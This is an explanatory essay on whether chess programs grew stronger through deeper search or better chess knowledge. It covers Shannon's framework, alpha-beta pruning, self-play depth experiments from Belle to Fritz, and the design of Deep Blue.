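# Brute-force search versus knowledge in computer chess, and what the dispute shows about crediting AI progress

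## What do "search" and "knowledge" mean in a chess program?

Computer chess is the field of research that builds programs to play chess. Its founding papers date from around 1950, and the first complete programs from the late 1950s. Its best-known result came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. For about half a century, researchers disagreed about why the programs were getting stronger. Some credited deeper search on faster machines, while others credited better chess knowledge and better algorithms. People now ask the same question about reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. Some observers credit their gains to a new training method, and others to more computation per question.

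### The game tree, minimax and the evaluation function

A game tree has the current position at its root. Each legal move leads to a new position, each legal reply leads to another, and so on until the game ends. Programmers count depth in plies. A ply is one move by one player. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces the word to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. Chess players often count a move by each side as one move, so a search "three moves deep" is six plies deep.

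A practical chess program has to stop its search early, score each position where it stops, and work back from those scores to choose a move. In principle, a computer could find the best first move by following every line to the end of the game and working backward, but Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated that this would take far too long. With about 30 legal moves in a position, a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ lines. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

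The rule for working back is minimax. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. Positive scores favor White, so Black picks the reply with the lowest score. The lowest score is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first move. A high score among the replies to the second move would not change this choice, since Black would avoid it. In a deeper tree, the program repeats the procedure, taking the minimum where Black is to move and the maximum where White is.

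The scores come from the evaluation function, the rule that puts a number on a position without searching any further. Shannon offered one as an illustration. If Δ stands for White's count minus Black's, it comes to:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3ΔB + 3ΔN + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The letters K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for three kinds of weak pawn (doubled, backward and isolated), and M for the number of legal moves. If White is a knight ahead but has one more isolated pawn than Black and six fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, or nearly two pawns in White's favor. The king's value of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else.

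A program of this kind stores its chess knowledge mainly in this formula. Shannon took the piece values from ordinary chess teaching and described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates. The formula also misjudges positions in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen and the search stops there, White appears to be nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. A programmer could add terms to the formula to allow for captures in progress, but Shannon preferred to keep searching until the position was quiet. A program can thus handle the same fact about a position through knowledge or search, and the choice is often one of convenience.

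Stopping the search at a fixed depth causes another error, the horizon effect: the program makes pointless delaying moves that push a loss just past the depth where the search ends. Marsland gives a position in which even a program searching eight plies may give up four pawns to postpone the capture of its queen, and then score the queen as saved.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as plain minimax without always scoring every end position. In Shannon's example of nine positions, suppose the program has found that White's first move is worth +1. It then tries the second move, and the first reply scores −7. Black can hold White to −7 or worse, so White will not play this move whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. If the reply that scores −6 also comes up first after White's third move, the program has scored 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 positions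 instead of nine. If the moves are searched in a worse order, it may have to score all nine. The name refers to the two bounds that the program carries through the tree. Alpha is the score that the player to move can already count on, and beta is the score above which the opponent would avoid the line.

Several groups arrived at the idea independently in the 1940s and 1950s. Programmers treated it as a rule of thumb that worked well until 1975, when, as van den Herik (2018), in *Computer chess*, recounts, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that it always returns the minimax value. They also proved how much it can save. In a tree with W moves at every position and a depth of D plies, minimax scores W^D end positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta scores only

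W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean half of D, rounded up in one term and down in the other. For three moves and two plies this gives the five positions of the example. Marsland puts the average in chess at about 35 legal moves. At six plies minimax then has to score 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, end positions, and alpha-beta at best about 86,000.

That makes the search more than 20,000 times smaller on the same machine and with the same evaluation function. But the reduction depends on the order in which the program examines the moves, and it has to choose that order before the search has found the best move. Estimating well which moves are likely to be best takes some knowledge of chess.

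### Type A and Type B programs

Shannon divided chess programs into two types. A Type A program examines every legal move down to a set depth, an approach later writers called full-width or brute-force search. Shannon expected it to play slowly and badly. Three moves by each side would produce about a billion positions, so even at one microsecond per evaluation (very optimistic for 1950), a single move would take more than 16 minutes. The search would reach only six plies, and it would stop there even in the middle of an exchange.

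A Type B program differs in two ways. It searches forcing lines until the position is quiet, meaning that no piece is under serious attack and there is no check on the board. It also screens moves before searching them. Shannon proposed scoring checks, captures and attacking moves high and most quiet moves low, and raising the score a move needs as the search goes deeper, so that the program searches fewer and fewer side lines. Later writers usually meant this screening when they wrote of selective search. It needs chess knowledge at every branch of the tree, not only at the end positions. Shannon saw that it could discard good moves, since a move that seems to give away a piece is often very strong.

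The case for Type B rested partly on how people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in one session that Shannon cites, the master looked at 16 lines and 44 positions. Evaluating a billion positions looked wasteful by comparison. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* lists de Groot's experiments and the absence of alpha-beta among the reasons early programmers favored Type B. Shannon's estimate for Type A assumes plain minimax. Alpha-beta at its best would have cut the billion evaluations to about 60,000, and the time from 16 minutes to less than a tenth of a second.

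Ignorance of alpha-beta cannot fully explain the expectation, which persisted after alpha-beta was known. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, his 1974 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hans Berliner argued that chess programs had gained almost nothing in strength between 1968 and 1973 and that the usual design was therefore near its limits. He objected that programs used the search tree to discover ideas as well as to check them, which gave the tree so many branches that the best programs reached only about five plies. His own program, CAPS-II, used descriptions of threats and their causes to decide what to search. It regularly searched ten plies deep, following an average of between 1.5 and 3 moves per position. It solved some deep problems that other programs could not, but it failed on others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and it did not play a complete game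 well.

### What the label "brute force" covers

Shannon used the phrase "brute force" more widely than later writers did. He thought that even a Type B program relied on it too much, and hoped for programs that would recognize typical positions as masters do. Later the phrase came to mean Type A, and it suggests a machine that plods through every possibility. No strong program worked like that. Alpha-beta is already an idea in software, and programmers added many more:

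- Move ordering puts likely refutations first, because alpha-beta saves most when the best move comes early. Programs try captures early, along with moves that have just refuted a neighboring line.
- A transposition table stores positions that the program has already searched. When a different order of moves leads to the same position, the program can look up the result.
- Iterative deepening searches to one ply, then two, then three, and so on. Marsland reports that early experimenters were surprised to find this often faster than going straight to the full depth. The stored results of each round improve the move ordering in the next.
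- Extensions carry forcing lines, such as checks and recaptures, beyond the set depth. A quiescence search plays out the remaining captures before the program evaluates.
- The null-move heuristic lets one side pass. If its position is still good enough to refute the line after a shallower search, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well and cuts the line off. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving at all.

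In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Kenneth Regan uses the effective branching factor, the number by which each extra ply multiplies the work, to show how much such ideas help. Without pruning, the factor would be 30 to 40. Alpha-beta cutoffs reduce it to about 6, and later heuristics to below 2. At a steady factor of 6, searching twelve plies requires examining about 2.2 billion positions, compared with about 4,000 at a factor of 2.

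The null move, and the related practice of searching unpromising moves less deeply, cut off lines that no one has proved irrelevant. A program that uses them is therefore not strictly full-width, though the label survived. In *From Minimax to Manhattan*, Marsland and Björnsson describe the programs of the late 1990s as using deep exhaustive searches to make up for primitive chess knowledge, but they also list the null move as standard in those programs. The Chessprogramming wiki places most present-day programs closer to Type A, with some features of Type B.

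### Three candidates for credit

A chess program can improve for at least three reasons: the machine examines more positions per second, the search algorithm needs fewer positions or chooses them better, or the program has more chess knowledge. Marsland and Björnsson treat these as separate sources of strength, and count stored opening moves and endgame tables as further help. Much of the dispute, however, was argued using only two terms, and it mattered which two were used.

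| Source of improvement | What changes | In "search versus knowledge" | In "hardware versus software" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | More positions per second | Search | Hardware |
| Better search algorithms | Fewer positions for the same depth, or more effort on critical lines | Search | Software |
| More chess knowledge | Better scores and better guesses about moves | Knowledge | Software |

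The two right-hand columns classify search algorithms differently. For example, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, contrast knowledge with "enhanced search", which they attribute to faster hardware, more efficient algorithms or both. A result that favors search over knowledge in this sense does not show that hardware mattered more than software, because part of the gain from search may come from better algorithms.

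Search and knowledge are even harder to separate in real machines. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, had special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions, and by 1980 it examined 160,000 positions per second. Its speed came from hardware designed around chess. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, this $17,000 machine beat the program Cray Blitz, running on a $10 million supercomputer, at a 1982 tournament. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, and Marsland notes that a faster computer allowed it to switch to full-width search and still keep much of its time-consuming chess knowledge. Every term in an evaluation function takes time to compute, so faster hardware can allow more knowledge as well as deeper search.

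### Measuring strength: the Elo rating

Researchers usually state improvements in chess programs in Elo points. The Elo system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player rated d points above the opponent, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, a lead of 200 points to 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. For example, a player 100 points ahead might win 40, draw 48 and lose 12 of 100 games. Among human players, a rating of 2200 informally marks a master, a grandmaster needs 2500, and only 11 players had passed 2800 when Regan wrote.

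The expected score rises more slowly as the rating gap grows. The first 100 points add 14 percentage points, while the step from 300 to 400 adds only about 6. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating also depends on the pool of opponents used to calculate it. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, and that the notable matches between people and machines over 40 years came to only a few hundred games. Developers therefore often measured progress by playing versions of a program against each other, which gives a difference in Elo points but does not by itself place either version on the human scale.

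## Why did exhaustive search overtake knowledge-guided programs, and what did experiments show?

Most early programmers shared Shannon's preference for Type B, and the machines of the 1950s were too slow for much else. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who used chess to study how people solve problems, described a selective program in 1958. It generated moves for each of a list of goals, such as keeping the king safe, staying level in material and controlling the center. It then played the first move whose score was good enough, without looking for the best one. Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, from the same period, kept seven plausible moves in every position and looked four plies ahead, which gives 7⁴ = 2,401 end positions. With 35 moves in every position, there would have been 1.5 million.

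Mac Hack Six, which Richard Greenblatt and two colleagues wrote at MIT, followed in 1967. Marsland judges it better than all earlier programs and most casual players, and credits it with a transposition table and more sophisticated move ordering and evaluation. It still searched selectively. In tournament games it typically examined 15 moves at each of the first two plies, nine at each of the next two and seven at the fifth.

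Marsland and Björnsson blame the early selective programs' poor play on their discarding good moves along with bad ones. These errors accumulate with depth. If a program's filter keeps the right move 95% of the time at each ply, it keeps every move of a five-ply line only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Once the filter has discarded one of those moves, searching the remaining moves more deeply will not recover the line.

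Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, thought the remedy was to copy a master's thinking more closely. His program, Pioneer, looked for a target to attack, traced the paths by which pieces could reach it, and added to its search tree only moves that helped or hindered them. It solved a few composed endgame studies by searching very small trees, but Botvinnik and his colleagues never got it to play whole games in competition.

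### The turn to full-width search

Full-width search had an early success in the mid-1960s, when a group at the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow won a match against a selective program that Alan Kotok and other MIT students had written. The Moscow group later wrote Kaissa, which won the first World Computer Chess Championship in 1974.

In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University replaced the selective program they had been competing with. Their new program, Chess 4.0, searched full-width and won that year's North American championship. Berliner's thesis, which argued that the usual design was near its limits, appeared a year later.

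Tournament results were mixed at first. At the 1974 world championship Chaos, a selective program, beat the favorite, Chess 4.0. By 1977 Slate and Atkin were running their program on a much faster computer, the Cyber 176, and Chess 4.6 won the second world championship and an exhibition game against Kaissa. Kaissa also had a faster machine by then, and Marsland takes the result as a sign that Chess 4.6 had been developed and tested far more. In 1978 Chess 4.7 lost a match to David Levy, an international master, but won one game, which the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* list as the first computer win over a master.

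Programmers moved towards exhaustive search for several reasons. Computers became faster and more programmers learned to use alpha-beta fully, so looking at every move took less time, while selective search still risked discarding a good move. The selective version of Cray Blitz dropped some moves from every position after a quick local evaluation, and in Marsland's account the time saved was often not worth the danger. Knowledge was also slow to acquire. Someone had to work out what a strong player knows, turn it into a rule, and check that the rule did no harm elsewhere. Schaeffer (2001) calls this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and says that developers of game programs met it early and gave up quality of knowledge for speed.

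The success of faster programs also influenced what researchers worked on. A contribution to the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at an international AI conference, argued that the link between speed and results encouraged short projects, such as making a move generator 10% faster, over long ones, such as building programs that learn. If that is right, the record of the 1980s understates what knowledge might have contributed, because fewer people were working on it.

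The best-known contest between the two approaches came at the third world championship, in Linz in 1980. Belle, with its special circuits, tied for first with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left by then, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge, and added that many AI researchers still resisted the idea in 1991.

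A playoff is weak evidence because the two programs differed in hardware, evaluation, search method and programmers, and a single mistake can decide the game. Belle's win showed that a program with little chess knowledge could beat a good selective program, but not how much search depth contributed to the result. Selective programs also did not disappear. In 1983 Awit, a Type B program from the University of Alberta, tied for second place at a tournament in New York.

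### Belle against itself

The first attempts to quantify the question compared different programs. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces them to 1978, when James Gillogly and Monroe Newborn worked independently. Gillogly plotted playing strength against the logarithm of machine power and called the result a technology curve. Newborn compared the number of positions that various programs searched in three minutes, about the time for one tournament move, with their tournament results. His rule of thumb was a gain of 100 rating points for each doubling of speed. But programs on faster machines often had better software too, so a curve drawn through their results combines the effects of speed and software.

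Ken Thompson removed that problem by having Belle play itself. Both sides used the same evaluation function, search and hardware, but one looked a ply deeper. In the first experiment, published in 1982, versions searching from three to eight plies played versions one ply deeper or shallower in 20-game matches, 100 games in all. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. Each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points.

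That figure agrees closely with Newborn's rule. If each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, a ply equals log₂ 5.5, or 2.46, doublings. At 100 points per doubling, that is 246 points.

In 1983 Condon and Thompson reported a larger experiment. Six versions, searching from four to nine plies, each played 20 games against every other, for a total of 300 games. The average gain was 217 points per ply. Condon and Thompson noticed that the deepest versions' ratings grew more slowly than Newborn's rule predicted, but they left any major conclusions to the reader. Later researchers mostly remembered the round figure of 200 points per ply and the nearly linear rise in ratings.

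In the early 1980s Thompson extrapolated from this figure and roughly estimated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. If each added ply kept improving play by the same amount, developers needed only to keep searching deeper.

Other groups repeated the experiment with their own programs. Heinz's survey of the published results gives these figures:

| Program, year | Difference between the two sides | Games per match | Average gain in Elo points |
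|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | One ply, from 3 to 8 plies | 20 | 246 per ply |
| Belle, 1983 | One or more plies, from 4 to 9 | 20 | 217 per ply |
| TechMate, 1988 | Search time | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
| Hitech, 1990 | One or more plies, from 4 to 9 | 16 | 195 per ply |
| Lotech, 1990 | One or more plies, from 4 to 9 | 16 | 232 per ply |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | Number of processors | 50 | 109 per doubling |
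| Phoenix, 1996 | One ply, from 3 to 9 plies | 20 | 228 per ply |
| The Turk, 1997 | One ply, from 3 to 9 plies | 80 | about 200 per ply |

The agreement is reasonable evidence that deeper search made these programs much stronger, but the experiments provide far less information about how the gains changed as search deepened. Zugzwang gained steadily over nine doublings of speed. TechMate's gains seemed to shrink slightly at long thinking times, but it played too few games there to be sure. The Turk's results even improved a little from six plies onward.

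Heinz showed why nobody could choose between these patterns. If a player scores a share w of the points in n games, the standard error of w is approximately

√(w(1 − w)/n).

The five-ply Belle scored 14½ out of 20 against the four-ply version, so its score fraction w is 0.725, with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.92, which corresponds to an advantage of about 20 to 425 Elo points. Matches of this size could not reliably detect a fall from 250 points per ply to 150. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments had measured a difference in strength with any confidence, and estimated that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

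### Varying knowledge as well as depth

Belle's matches held knowledge constant, so they could not show whether an extra ply helps a program with a lot of chess knowledge as much as one with little. Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling studied this at Carnegie Mellon in 1990. Berliner, who in 1974 had argued for guiding the search with knowledge, now led the team behind Hitech, a machine with special hardware for fast search. The team removed much of Hitech's chess knowledge to make a second version, Lotech. Each version played at six depths, from four to nine plies, which made 12 players. Every pair of players met in 16 games, for a total of 1,056.

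Lotech gained an average of 232 rating points from each additional ply, compared with 195 for Hitech. If both averages use the same rating scale, the advantage Hitech got from its extra knowledge shrank by about 185 points (5 × 37) between four plies and nine, which is nearly the value of one ply. This would be expected if searching deeper provides some of the same information as the extra knowledge.

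Heinz found these results statistically insignificant too, so they are weak evidence. Rating gains appeared to shrink from six plies onward, with no clear trend at greater depths. But the design improved on Belle's because it allowed the value of search to depend on the amount of knowledge, a dependence that a single figure such as "200 points per ply" leaves out.

Berliner and colleagues also warned that an extra ply that adds 200 rating points against a copy of the same program may add considerably less against other programs or people. Anyone who adds up such gains to predict when a machine will reach a given human rating will predict it too early.

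### The noisy oracle

In 1997, Junghanns and Schaeffer asked how much search a given amount of knowledge can replace, and vice versa. They began with two extreme cases. A program with perfect knowledge of a game needs no search, because it can tell the true value of each move, while a program that searches every line to the end of the game needs no knowledge beyond the rules. Neither is possible in chess, so every real program combines search and knowledge.

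A graph of this trade-off has search on one axis and knowledge on the other. A curve joins the combinations that play equally well, from deep search with crude knowledge to shallow search with good knowledge. Search has a natural unit, the ply, but knowledge does not. Counting the terms in an evaluation function would not measure knowledge, since one good term can be worth more than ten poor ones, and a bad one makes the program worse.

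Junghanns and Schaeffer therefore introduced a measure they called the "noisy oracle". In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of correct answers. Adding noise makes its answers less reliable, which gives a scale from perfect knowledge to none. The quality of a program's knowledge then means how often and how badly it misleads the program, regardless of which facts about pawns or kings it contains. This lets researchers compare knowledge across games as different as chess and Othello.

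Junghanns and Schaeffer used this measure to draw a revised trade-off curve, which they supported with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers. Their model implies that each additional ply replaces less knowledge as the search gets deeper. This fit Othello and checkers well, because experimenters had already found that each further ply brought a smaller benefit. In chess, the published results suggested a constant gain, but Junghanns and Schaeffer argued that these results were misleading because of features of chess and the programs that played it.

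In a companion paper, *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued that chess programs searching up to nine plies still made so many errors that the diminishing benefit of deeper search did not show up in their game results. In summarizing the argument, Heinz adds the unusual length of self-play games as a second reason.

A simple calculation shows how the two work together. Suppose that on 5% of moves the shallower program makes a serious mistake that one more ply would have avoided. In a game of 80 moves, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or 98%. Suppose that at greater depth the rate falls to 2.5%. An extra ply then helps half as often, but the chance of at least one mistake is still 87%. The stronger side would win nearly as many games as before, so its advantage would look almost constant to an observer who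 counted only wins. In a game of 40 moves, the same change would reduce the chance from 87% to 64%, which is much easier to notice.

This is why it helps to look at individual moves as well as final results. Junghanns and colleagues plotted how often searching another ply changed the program's choice of move, and how often the change made a large difference to the score. They also compared the final results of self-play games with the results if the games had been stopped after 10, 15 or up to 50 moves. The Turk's games averaged more than 80 moves, long enough for the distinction to matter.

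Counting how often a deeper search changes a program's chosen move can overstate the benefit of searching deeper, because a switch between two nearly equal moves counts as much as a switch that saves the game. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monroe Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. At each depth from nine to 14, it switched to a new best move in about 15% to 17% of positions. Heinz found much the same with his own program, DarkThought, as deep as 16 plies. These steady rates are compatible with diminishing returns, since the switches could matter less as depth increases.

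Heinz accepted that Junghanns and colleagues had improved understanding of the problem, but doubted that their evidence would survive rigorous statistical testing. The checkers evidence had a similar weakness. In *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) calculated that the 40-game matches played by the checkers program Chinook left an error of about 5 or 6 percentage points in each score, which was too large for the matches to establish the trend. Fierz still thought the conclusion was correct.

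In August 1992 the checkers program Chinook, which used deep search and large endgame databases, played Marion Tinsley for the human world championship. Tinsley won by four games to two, with the rest drawn. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that the brute-force methods of the time would not be enough by themselves to beat human champions at games of that complexity. One match against an exceptional player cannot establish a general limit, but it made the limits of search a practical question, because a developer who expects little from searching one ply deeper has a reason to spend the machine's time on knowledge instead.

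### Thousands of games with Fritz

Heinz designed his own experiment to be large enough to settle whether returns diminish at all. He chose Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, so that other researchers could buy it and repeat the work. The two sides again differed by one ply, at depths from five to 12. They played two games from each of a varied set of openings, switching colors for the second. First Heinz had the eight-ply version play 2,500 games against an identical copy. White scored 51.4%, which suggested that the openings were fair.

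The first report, in 2000, covered 14,650 further games, with at least 1,050 in each match. Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games. Haworth's *Self-Play* gives the final results as follows. Wins and losses are those of the deeper-searching side.

| Depths in plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Advantage in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
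| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | 84 |

By the last match, an extra ply was worth about half as much as in the first two. From the 2000 data, Heinz could already say with 95% confidence that an extra ply was worth less in the matches of nine plies against eight and deeper than in the two shallowest matches. The data did not rule out a single drop with constant gains before and after it, though Heinz thought this very unlikely.

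Haworth then showed that Heinz had been too cautious. Heinz had used a model with only two outcomes and treated a draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the random variation. Heinz had also compared the far ends of separate confidence intervals instead of testing the difference between two scores directly. After correcting both points, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident that the deeper side's score falls over the sequence of matches won by the 6-, 8-, 10- and 12-ply versions, and also over the sequence won by the 7-, 9- and 11-ply versions. Some neighboring matches remain too close to separate, and the final drop, from 92 points to 84, could still be chance.

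The deeper side lost about as often at 12 plies as at eight, but it won less often and drew more. Both sides were playing better, and a player who makes fewer mistakes is harder to beat, even for an opponent who sees further. The advantage from an extra ply must eventually shrink, because chess is a finite game and at some enormous depth both sides would play perfectly. The experiments concern how soon that decline begins, and for Fritz it had begun by eight or nine plies. An advantage of 84 points is still substantial, so a developer in 2000 had good reason to want the twelfth ply.

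Heinz recommended repeating the test with other programs, in case the result was peculiar to Fritz. In 2007 Guid and Bratko had Crafty, Rybka and Shredder analyze more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that how the returns from deeper search diminish depends on the quality of the evaluation function and the value of the position, so a single curve may not fit all programs and positions.

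### What self-play can measure

Self-play between copies of a program that differ only in search depth isolates the effect of depth on results unusually well. Neither the technology curves of the 1970s nor the Belle–Chaos playoff could isolate that effect.

The drawback of self-play is that both copies share the same evaluation function and therefore the same errors. If the program overrates a certain attack, its opponent overrates it too and is less likely to punish the mistake. Tactics that one copy finds and the other misses then largely decide the games, and an extra ply helps most with such tactics. Part of the deeper-searching copy's advantage disappears against a differently built program or a person who understands the position better. Self-play ratings of later programs such as Stockfish have the same problem.

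The ply is also an inconsistent unit. Heinz points out that "fixed depth" has at least two meanings. In theory, every line has the same length. In practice, the program usually stops after a set number of rounds of iterative deepening, but still extends some lines and cuts others short. Heinz's Fritz worked this way, so its 12 plies were not 12 plies of exhaustive search. The computation needed for an extra ply also varies between programs. At a branching factor of 5.5, Belle's 217 points per ply come to 88 points per doubling of computation. A gain of 84 points per ply would equal 84 points per doubling for a program with a branching factor of 2, but only about 32 for one with a factor of 6. A decline in gains per ply within one experiment can be real, but comparing gains per ply between a program from 1983 and one from 2000 means very little without knowing how much computation each needs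 for an extra ply.

The Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* records the objection that a one-ply advantage is proportionally smaller at greater depth. On this view, the advantage of six plies over five should be compared with that of 12 over 10, and only a smaller advantage in the second case would prove diminishing returns. Which comparison is right depends on the question. Single plies are the right comparison for predicting the gains from faster hardware, as long as each extra ply multiplies the work by about the same factor at any depth, because going from 10 plies to 12 would multiply the work by that factor squared.

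None of these experiments shows how much credit belongs to hardware and how much to software. Belle's search depth came partly from circuits Thompson built and partly from alpha-beta, and a match between its eight-ply and nine-ply versions would have had the same result whichever of the two supplied the extra ply.

The boundary between search and knowledge is even less firm. Schaeffer writes "Search is knowledge!" in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides. Suppose White has a pawn five steps from promotion, and the black king is too far away to catch it. A chess player knows this from a simple rule about the distance between king and pawn. If a programmer puts that rule into the evaluation function, a program that looks only one ply ahead can recognize the position as winning. Without the rule, a program searching nine plies reaches White's fifth move, when the pawn becomes a queen, and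 evaluates the position about the same way. Its programmer never had to know the rule.

Search can replace knowledge only when the consequences arrive before the search stops. A program that searches nine plies can do without the rule about the king and the pawn. But if an isolated pawn will fall 30 moves later, the loss is far deeper than any search in these experiments could reach, so the program still needs something like the half pawn that Shannon's formula deducts.

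## What won the 1997 match for Deep Blue?

Deep Blue examined far more positions per second than earlier chess machines, and it had one of the most detailed evaluation functions anyone had built. When it beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, people who credited search and people who credited knowledge could both cite the win as evidence.

In 1989, Kasparov won two exhibition games against Deep Thought, a machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and others had built at Carnegie Mellon. IBM hired Hsu and Campbell that year to continue the work. Their new machine, Deep Blue, played Kasparov over six games in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. The score was 2–2 after four games, but Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2. In the 1997 rematch in New York, Deep Blue lost the first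 game, won the second, drew the next three and won the sixth to take the match 3½–2½.

### The machine

The 1997 machine, described in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP, a parallel computer with 30 nodes. Each node controlled 16 special-purpose chess chips, so the machine had 480. Each chip could generate moves, run an alpha-beta search and evaluate positions on its own, at 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Working without pause, the chips together would have searched about a billion positions per second. In practice the machine searched about 100 million per second in positions full of captures and threats, and close to 200 million in quiet ones. During the match it averaged 126 million per second in searches longer than a minute, below the 200 million that IBM had announced.

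Deep Blue's search had three layers. In the 12-ply example in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), one node searches the first four plies, and all 30 nodes then search the resulting positions four plies further. The chips search the last four plies, then play out captures and some checks before evaluating. Since four plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, the nodes handled less than 1% of the positions, although they searched two-thirds of the depth. The programmers could therefore add elaborate rules to the nodes' part of the search without slowing the whole search much.

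Splitting a search among many processors wastes some of the work, because alpha-beta often needs the result for one move before it can skip part of the next. Campbell and colleagues estimated from indirect evidence that the full machine's efficiency was about 8% in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. At those rates, 480 chips are equivalent to about 38 to 58 chips working without waste.

In a three-minute search, Deep Blue reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies. It would have reached about two plies deeper if the team had not also designed it to follow forcing lines much further. After Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an international master who clearly looked deeper than the machine, the team had concluded that no program searching all lines equally could look as far ahead as strong players do.

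The program kept a running credit for each side to decide which lines to search deeper. A move could earn credit if it was much better than the alternatives, if it was the only legal move, or if the player faced a serious threat. Credit was counted in quarters of a ply. When a side had more than two plies of credit, the program used some of it to extend the line. A credit of 2.5 plies added one extra ply, and 3.25 added two. A single forced reply seldom changed the depth, but a long series of them could take the search to about 40 plies.

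The evaluation function included about 8,000 features of a position, while Shannon's example had ten terms. The score was essentially the sum of the features' values. Some features recorded only that a certain piece was on a certain square, while others combined several facts. The value of a rook, for example, depended on whether either side had a pawn on the same file, what blocked the rook's path, how central the file was and how many rooks were on it. A table for each color held 192 combinations of these facts. If the file led towards the enemy king, the rook also counted in the score for king safety, which mattered less as pieces left the board.

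Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who joined the team full-time in August 1996, looked for positions that Deep Blue misjudged. In a New York Times article, *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), Benjamin recalled that the machine would open a file for a rook by exchanging pawns too early. It needed to give the rook some value for standing on the file before the exchange. In the final evaluation function, a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture got about half the value it would get on an open file. Campbell and colleagues call this feature critically important in game 2.

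Deep Blue's chips took the same time to evaluate a position however many features they recognized, so adding chess knowledge did not reduce search depth, as it would in an ordinary program. The extra work went into designing the chip, and no one could add a feature after it was manufactured. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. The special hardware thus supplied much of the chess knowledge as well as the speed.

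The opening book was small, with about 4,000 positions chosen by hand, mostly by Benjamin. The team also computed an "extended book" from 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave each known move a bonus or penalty based on how often and how recently grandmasters had played it, how strong those players were and how well they had done. The bonus could reach half a pawn, and Deep Blue weighed it against the results of its search. In game 2, Deep Blue played nine moves from the opening book and eight more from the extended book without searching. The machine also had endgame databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces, but only game 4 came close to needing them.

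### The builders' five factors

Campbell and colleagues list five contributions to the victory, without ranking them: the single-chip search engine, the massively parallel system, the emphasis on search extensions, the complex evaluation function and the effective use of a grandmaster game database. They conclude that no single factor decided the match. They call the large search capacity, the uneven search and the evaluation function all critical, and say that other factors also played a role.

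The parallel system looks like hardware, the search extensions like an algorithm, and the evaluation function and game database like knowledge. The chip fits more than one category, because it was hardware that also contained the evaluation function.

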